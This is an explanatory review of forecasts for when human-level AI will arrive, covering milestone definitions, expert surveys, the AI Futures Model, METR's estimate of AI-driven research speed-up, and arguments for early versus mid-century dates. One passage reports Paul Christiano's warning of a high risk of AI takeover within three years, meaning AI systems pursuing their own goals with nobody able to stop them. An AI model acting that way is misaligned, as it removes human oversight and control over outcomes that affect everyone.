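# When human-level AI might arrive, and how long the transition to it could last

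## What human-level AI means and how its arrival is forecast

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. It is most often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). When it arrives matters to anyone making decisions whose benefits take decades to appear, such as training for a profession or designing a pension system, but forecasters disagree widely about the date.

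In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to outdo the world's best AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Half a year earlier, the median expert on a large standing panel had forecast AGI for 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI already exists, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such claims premature in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

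These people disagree about the world, but they also define human-level AI differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to definitions, but not all of it. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

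### The milestones

Two of the best-known definitions come from surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

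The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation of labour only by 2116, even though the two should arrive close together because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart. They suggest that respondents may have counted physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. The words "every task" clearly include physical work, but it is less clear that respondents included it, which adds uncertainty to any date for HLMI.

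The 2050 figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose definition of AGI has a narrower scope. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of their occupation on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI in this sense could therefore exist while people still did all physical work. The system is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, even if they improve later. It must be commercially available, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast the year in which most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

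Legg (2023) sets a lower bar in the talk *System Two Safety*, describing AGI as an agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Legg now calls this "minimal AGI" and reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's test. A system must pass all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for weak points for months and find none.

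Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" to mean something much harder to achieve. In remarks that the AI critic Gary Marcus transcribed with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), Hassabis required "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, as well as physical intelligence. Legg could therefore call a system AGI when Hassabis would not, and each would be correct by his own definition.

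The AI Futures Project more or less abandoned the term because of this kind of confusion. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses a sequence of narrower milestones, three of which recur throughout the debate.

The lowest threshold is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could pass this threshold and still keep its engineers, because people and AI together may do better than either alone.

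AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher level when a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An Automated Coder may fall short of this level because it lacks research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a concrete test, the AI Futures Project asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the US do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not automate all of them at once, since there may be too little computing power to run enough copies.

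From easiest to hardest, the milestones run roughly like this:

| Milestone | Work it covers | Human standard | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | The company's engineers, without AI | No |
| Minimal AGI | Typical cognitive tasks | Most people | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | The world's best researchers, without AI | No |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | No |
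| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | No |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers, at lower cost | Yes, on its wording |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers, at lower cost | Yes |

Some of these milestones could arrive in a different order. Minimal AGI requires fairly shallow ability across a broad range of tasks, while the Automated Coder requires deep ability in a narrow one, so a laboratory might reach either first. A company might also have Top-Expert-Dominating AI internally that does not yet count as LEAP's AGI, because it is not for sale or costs ten times a human salary. The steps may also take different amounts of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI forecasts, expects the harder cognitive milestones to come quickly after a Superhuman AI Researcher, because its owner can use it to build better AI.

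### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone. It is most useful when it gives the probability of arrival by each year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival, and people often quote it as though it were a predicted date.

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 gives a median of 2035 for the arrival of human-level AI. Half of the probability lies in the nine years from 2027 through 2035. If the forecaster spreads it evenly, each year gets about 5.6%, and the three years before 2030 get about 17% in total. A forecaster who thinks the later years are more likely might give those three years only 10%. Either way, a median of 2035 is consistent with a real chance of arrival before 2030.

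The half of the probability that falls after the median can be spread over decades. In August 2026 Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. His median is about two and a half years after his 10% date, but his 90% date is almost 41 years after his median. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the same update, gave January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030 for the same probabilities. The two forecasters' medians are a little over two years apart and their 90% dates are forty years apart, so comparing only their medians would miss most of their disagreement. Timelines tend to be lopsided in this way because AI cannot arrive in the past, but many obstacles could delay it.

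In a distribution like that, the single most likely year usually comes before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around the year they thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. They added a note to clarify this more than seven months after publication. The mean is unhelpful because a few very large answers can dominate it. When the 2023 survey asked researchers how many years it would take for full automation of labour to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000, because a few of them gave enormous numbers.

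That last pair of figures comes from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the survey that recommends reporting two points on the distribution instead of a single year. It finds that the median researcher sees a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These figures describe the median researcher's uncertainty, not how much researchers disagree with each other. For 2048, the middle half of researchers gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%, so few of them may hold the median view.

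Most timelines also depend on a condition. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. LEAP's 50% date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's medians gives a rough estimate of the chance without that condition, about 40% by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, the panel's 75% date, which would put the unconditional 50% date between those two years.

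The AI Futures Project's condition affects the near end of the forecast. Until August 2026, the project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and its members had in practice assumed different things. They then settled on forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast for 2027 likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 on that assumption, but also sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. The milestone is then less likely than not, even though the forecaster's opinion of the technology hasn't changed. If governments did impose such a slowdown, missing the milestone in 2027 would not count against the original forecast.

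### Three dates for one capability

Even with the milestone and the condition fixed, a forecast could refer to at least three successive dates: when the capability first exists in a laboratory, when a company sells it at a price that makes it worth using, and when most organisations have changed how they work to use it. Sarma and colleagues make a similar division, and point out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. So a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both come true.

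LEAP's definition of AGI falls under the middle date because it requires the system to be on sale within a cost limit. The other milestones concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Specialists also confuse these dates. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question told respondents to set adoption aside.

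Two forecasts about AI and the same job can be years apart and both be right if one predicts when AI will be able to do the job and the other predicts when the job will end in most firms. In an invented example, a laboratory has a model in 2028 that can take a household insurance claim from first notice to payment as reliably as an experienced handler, but each claim uses $300 of computing and the handler costs the insurer $80. By 2030 the computing costs $20 and a software firm sells the service. An insurer that buys it must still connect it to old policy records, agree with its regulator on who answers for a wrongful refusal, and reorganise a department. A few insurers do this within a year, and most have done it by 2039, eleven years after the model could first do the job.

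The gaps could be far shorter than that, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once and sufficiently capable AI might help install itself. The gaps could also be longer if laws slow adoption or a developer decides to keep a system to itself.

Adoption is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after it exists. Firms can adopt AI for augmentation or automation. In augmentation, AI makes a person more productive while the person still directs or finishes the work, as when a claims handler reads a decision that AI has drafted, corrects it and signs it. In automation, AI does the task without a person, as when small claims are paid without anyone looking at them. One department can do both, so the number of firms that "use AI" is a poor guide to how many jobs AI can replace.

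The transition is the period from AI's first substantial effect on work to the point where AI can do most work without people, in real organisations and at a price they would pay. A laboratory demonstration does not end the transition if, for example, no insurer can yet run its claims department without people.

Four views dominate the debate about when human-level AI will arrive and how long the transition will last. Some forecasters expect it before 2030. Others, including the median expert on LEAP, expect it between the 2030s and the middle of the century. A third group thinks firms and institutions will need decades to absorb AI, no matter what laboratories achieve or how soon. A fourth expects AI mainly to augment people for a time before it can replace them.

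Only the two forecasts of arrival contradict each other. Someone who expects slow adoption can also expect human-level AI to arrive in the laboratory in 2028. The augmentation view is about the order of events, so it is compatible with any date. AI might augment people for eighteen months and replace them in 2028, or augment them for forty years and replace them in the 2060s.

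## The case for arrival before 2030

Most forecasters who expect human-level AI before 2030 make versions of the same argument. AI companies keep putting more resources into their models, and the models' abilities have risen steadily as a result. The models are now good enough to help with AI research, which should speed up progress. If they are already close to human level, a few more years at this pace would get them there.

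### The argument from continued scaling

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, identifies four drivers of AI progress. The oldest is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the pretrained model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The third is giving a model more computing power when it answers, so that it reasons for longer. The fourth is agent software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. In March 2025 Todd argued that all four would keep working through 2028. They have so far, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

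The argument assumes that companies can keep increasing these inputs, although chips, electricity, investment and skilled staff are all limited. Even forecasters with early dates expect some slowing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, before counting any help from AI. Companies could expand RL very quickly from 2024 because it used a small share of their training compute, but they can't keep up that rate once RL uses most of that compute. For this reason, Kokotajlo thought at the end of 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

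By November 2026 progress had sped up. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said that month that the current pace can't last indefinitely but that there is "really no evidence" it will slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Those four years run past the start of 2030, so a shortage of chips or power that began in 2032 would come too late to affect this argument.

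Capability has followed the inputs closely. Todd notes that AI scored 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Christiano cites a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours each. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that AI did under 2% of them acceptably in late 2025 and about 40% a year later. Todd adds that early scores are easy to misread. If ability grows by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay very low for years and then rise quickly.

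Extending these trends to human-level AI assumes that test scores rise in line with the ability to do real work. They may not, because tests favour tasks that a computer can mark. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability. When results are cheap and easy to check, that length is about 20 times what it is on the standard task set from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. On tasks drawn at random from the work of AI companies, it is only a half or a third of the METR figure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on such tests greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

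The argument becomes much stronger if AI can speed up AI research, because AI then needs to master only one profession before it can help with the others. Christiano cites mathematics as a precedent, saying that AI advanced it more in October 2026 than in the whole previous decade, and asks what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. Machine learning is messier than mathematics, and its experiments use scarce computing power, but AI companies are trying much harder to automate it. The comparison holds only if a shortage of skilled work mainly limits AI research. If a shortage of computing power limits it more, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

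Today's methods may still lack something essential. Demis Hassabis has named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The two limits Kokotajlo finds most plausible in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) are that models don't learn on the job and that they need far more examples than people do. But he doubts that AI must overcome either one before it can automate most AI research. A company can retrain its models often, give agents large files of notes and pool what thousands of working agents have learned. Automated research could then find whatever is missing, so this argument doesn't require today's methods to reach human level themselves.

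### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project turned this argument into a mathematical model, which produces dates by simulating many futures with different assumptions. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains with three times as much computing power as a year ago, and its improved algorithms could match last year's model with half the power, its effective compute has grown sixfold. The project usually translates effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The leading score was 161 in August 2026 and was rising by about 15 points a year.

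To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it would take. The original method used time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. It extended the trend in METR's measurements until the horizon reached a length at which the authors judged that AI could replace a company's programmers.

This method relies heavily on two judgements. The first is how long the horizon must be, which nobody knows. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one year, at 80% success, because a new Claude model had impressed him. The second judgement, which matters just as much, is the shape of the trend. In December 2025 his settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, but in 2034 if the doublings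 stayed equally hard. With equally hard doublings at the faster pace of recent years, about one every four months, the date was 2030.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other methods. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

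Changing the assumptions about uplift one at a time moves that date by a year or so in simple extrapolations, much less than changing the shape of the time-horizon trend did. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. If uplift starts at 1.2, the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2029. Surveys of staff at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, suggest that uplift doubles every three and a half months. If it does, and starts at 2, the Automated Coder arrives in late 2027.

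The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the authors guess how much a company would earn when it had just built an Automated Coder and work back to a capability level. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company spends on serving customers. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the parameters for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters but may have leaned towards their existing views.

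After coding, the remaining skill to automate is research taste. Computing power is scarce, so a researcher who picks better experiments gets more from the same machines. The authors estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. The model assumes that AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when that taste matches the best human's.

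Automation speeds up progress throughout. Better AI writes code faster and chooses better experiments, which makes software more efficient. More efficient software raises effective compute, which produces better AI. But each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and the supply of computing power for experiments grows slowly.

Runaway acceleration requires each doubling of AI's boost to research to take less time than the one before. If each takes 0.7 times as long, and the first takes six months, even an endless series of doublings would fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months. In practice the doublings would end sooner, at whatever limits intelligence has. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the feedback weakens and further progress depends more on new computing power. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the median ratio was 1.2 when only research taste improved, but the doublings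 sped up in 38% of simulations.

Only some of the model's parameters come from data, and its developers call the rest intuitive guesses. The model also does not account for the possibility that companies will run short of useful training data. Partly for that reason, in December 2025 Lifland moved his own median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. But the model also leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could speed up the later stages.

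### The November 2026 forecast

In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Making every employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress less, because faster employees would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

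Within days Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone closest to human-level AI as most people understand it, they give probabilities between 35% and 65% before 2028. They used six methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
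|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extension of recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the rising effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
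| Exponential extension of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the most elaborate method and is the hardest to trust. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three authors' versions, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 at under 4%. To get the new date, the authors kept the rare simulations in which that had happened and discarded the rest. This works well if events have followed one of the model's less likely paths. But if the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the remaining simulations may match the November figure for the wrong reasons, in which case they are a poor guide to 2027. The authors looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

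They also found that the date moves later if they keep only simulations that match a second estimate, a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. The simpler methods depend less on the model's inner workings and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, which are more defensible than February. Several of these methods assume no further acceleration from automation, so in that respect they may be too cautious.

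Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of this evidence but draws a weaker conclusion. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He worries that people have started to treat a possibility as the baseline. When growth is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the predicted date by a lot. He therefore thinks plans should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

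### Other forecasters with early dates

In October 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years (2028 or 2029). In January he had said five to ten years, and in May about 2030, give or take a year. He has proposed a demanding test for AGI as he defines it, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

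The autumn's mathematical results wouldn't meet the standard Hassabis set in January. In remarks transcribed by Marcus, Hassabis said an AGI would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, not just solve an existing one. He also said robotics was still far from human physical ability. Marcus agreed with Hassabis's slower January forecast and expects no AGI this decade. If Hassabis still includes physical skills in his definition, his new date requires very fast progress in robotics as well as in reasoning.

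The milestone Legg forecasts before 2030 is much easier than the one Hassabis expects by then. In September Legg was comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA. But in December 2025 he had expected full AGI to follow three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and that gap still held, full AGI would come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. So Legg's forecast supports arrival before 2030 only if minimal AGI counts as human-level AI.

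Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The stated reason is that AI is speeding up research and could create a self-reinforcing loop.

Christiano's best-known forecast is about danger rather than a capability milestone. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and nobody can stop them. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and hopes it will be much lower because they won't. He says he has no quantitative model behind these numbers and that any figure is a subjective opinion.

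A high risk of takeover by late 2029 implies a substantial chance of extremely capable AI by then, but not necessarily a chance above 50%. Christiano's forecast of the pace of progress bears more directly on timelines. Infobae reports that he now gives about a two-thirds chance of sustained acceleration, up from 50% two months earlier, and that he considers the data weak. He has also said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, billions of AI systems could be better than the best humans at everything in four years, which would be late 2030, just after the period this argument covers.

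### How much depends on Anthropic's data

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and its best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check that figure, METR's most important conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report. The removed material includes most of the evidence METR found most convincing, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Mother Jones reports that an Anthropic co-founder said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. The magazine also notes that METR takes no money from AI laboratories but depends on their cooperation for access. It adds that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

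In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz replies that METR's findings should have surprised nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He also points out that the acceleration is clear only when the chart includes unreleased models, which outsiders normally don't see. These points make METR's result less surprising, but it still isn't independent of Anthropic, which supplied both the earlier estimate and the new data.

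The blogger Karthik Tadepalli offers another explanation for the speed-up. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. In one published model of AI research, doubling that power relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI's help stayed the same. If he is right, AI would account for less of the acceleration, and forecasts that extrapolate its effect would overestimate the pace of progress.

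Tadepalli also doubts the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report, which reached twelvefold in October. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep their latest AI, their answers implied a gain of about 1.3 times. The AI Futures Project accepts that staff probably exaggerate. In August, three months before Tadepalli wrote, it argued that a constant exaggeration would not hide how quickly the gains are growing. That answers part of the objection, but a forecast also depends on the starting level, and an inflated one makes the predicted date earlier.

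The forecasts would change without METR's estimate, but not by much. In August, before the estimate existed, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. The case for 2027 therefore depends mostly on the redacted data, while the case for arrival before 2030 depends on it much less.

### Shared sources and commercial interests

Agreement among forecasters on a date is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately, because many of them read and influence each other. Kokotajlo chose his five-month doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to predictions by researchers at AI companies, and it names METR's report as the biggest influence on its November forecast. That report also led many others to revise their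 dates. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world in which, for example, Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

This overlap doesn't always bring dates forward. Out of deference, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than the survey data suggested, and Mowshowitz read the same report as the others and stayed below 50%. Some of the evidence is also public, including the benchmark scores and the mathematical proofs, and Hassabis and Legg can see Google's internal work. Still, the early forecasts probably amount to only two or three independent judgements.

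Hassabis and Legg also work for a company that benefits when investors and customers expect AGI soon. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. Some groups that warn about AI also have an interest, since alarm helps them raise money.

These interests are a reason to discount the forecasts, but not proof that the dates are wrong. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Both DeepMind founders have denied that AGI already exists, although saying it does would help a company sell AI more than forecasting it for 2028. Commercial interest also doesn't explain the earliest forecasts, which come from people who want the industry to slow down. The AI Futures Project is calling for an industry-wide pause, and Christiano thinks companies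 should probably slow down now.

### From AI research to all other expert work

Tadepalli's most important objection is that a Superhuman AI Researcher might not lead quickly to human-level AI. People with later timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but expect progress to stall afterwards, because other professions require data that companies don't have. A model can practise AI research on a computer and get experimental results within hours, while a hospital manager or a trial lawyer may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, if they ever do. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives people who expect this obstacle no reason to change their minds.

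The AI Futures Project concedes part of this point. It calls its model's step from AI research skill to general ability very rough, and it gives lower probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 than it would if it expected such AI to follow immediately from a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its main reply is that a company with superhuman AI researchers could set them to work on this problem, for instance by finding methods that learn from far fewer examples. Nobody has tested this, but if such researchers existed by the end of 2027, the company would have two years to try before 2030.

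## The case for arrival between the 2030s and mid-century

Large surveys of experts have mostly put human-level AI somewhere between the late 2030s and about 2060. Many researchers also think today's AI lacks abilities that a human-level system would need, and that companies will take more than a few years to develop them. These arguments now matter more than the survey dates, because most respondents answered before the advances of 2026.

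### Surveys of AI researchers

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the earlier surveys in 2012 and 2013. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), they defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median estimate among their 170 respondents was a 50% chance of reaching it around 2040 to 2050. Later surveys use the same term for the much harder milestone described earlier.

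AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked published AI researchers about the harder milestone four times. The sample sizes below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
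| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, during which ChatGPT launched. AI Impacts had also begun inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

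The same researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the expected dates for 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or finding a security flaw, moved one year earlier on average. The contrast suggests that ChatGPT changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of what it would do next, although dates for near-term tasks also have less room to move.

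AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. About 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found the researchers it invited.

Academics also have a professional reason to be cautious. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces their dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when AI researchers had a reputation for promising too much. Both effects would make the survey dates too late. A survey of AI company staff would give dates that are too early, because they benefit when others expect rapid progress.

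The size of the recent revisions is another reason to doubt the dates. The HLMI date moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, which were about two and a half years apart. Someone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year should move it now, because the news they expect is already a reason to change it. But the surveys don't show how far to move it, and anyone who had extended the trend from 2016 to 2022 would have predicted almost no change.

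### Why two similar questions gave such different dates

Physical work and adoption may account for part of the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey. Several other differences between the questions could also have contributed.

Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question was asked without these preliminary questions. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who thinks about work in general.

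Both milestones depend on the last thing that machines learn to do, so respondents to either question should have thought about the hardest cases. If the HLMI respondents didn't, their date is too early for HLMI as AI Impacts defined it. It may still be a reasonable date for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, which is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI.

Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job, or expected someone somewhere to go on working. That could explain almost any delay, but respondents would have had to ignore the instruction to consider only feasibility. The HLMI question, unlike the one about occupations, also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Fear of disruption could account for some of the gap, but respondents would need to think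 disruption very likely for it to add 69 years.

Even the way the question was asked made a large difference. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely HLMI was by certain years, and asked others in what year it would reach certain probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, so its precision is misleading.

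Researchers' estimates of past progress support the earlier of the two milestone dates. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, or 2042, without allowing for any acceleration. That is close to the HLMI forecast and far from 2116, although reaching human level in one area of AI is easier than automating every occupation.

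People who quote only the HLMI date leave out half of the evidence. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported the preliminary 2022 result and acknowledged that omitting the answers about full automation was a bias. Adamczewski's reanalysis includes both sets of answers, which is why its range extends to 2103. Neither approach shows how researchers would answer if they noticed that the two questions were nearly the same.

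Other forecasts from the same period also varied widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a review in which the forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043, and the AI safety experts Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky had medians of 2040 and 2060. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Estimates from mathematical models varied even more. One model, which estimated the computing power needed by comparing AI with the human brain, gave 2052, while another gave a date after the year 3000. These models had too little in common for their average to mean much.

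### The expert panel's forecast

LEAP provides more recent evidence than the surveys of published researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. It also surveys superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Wave 8 of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

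The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

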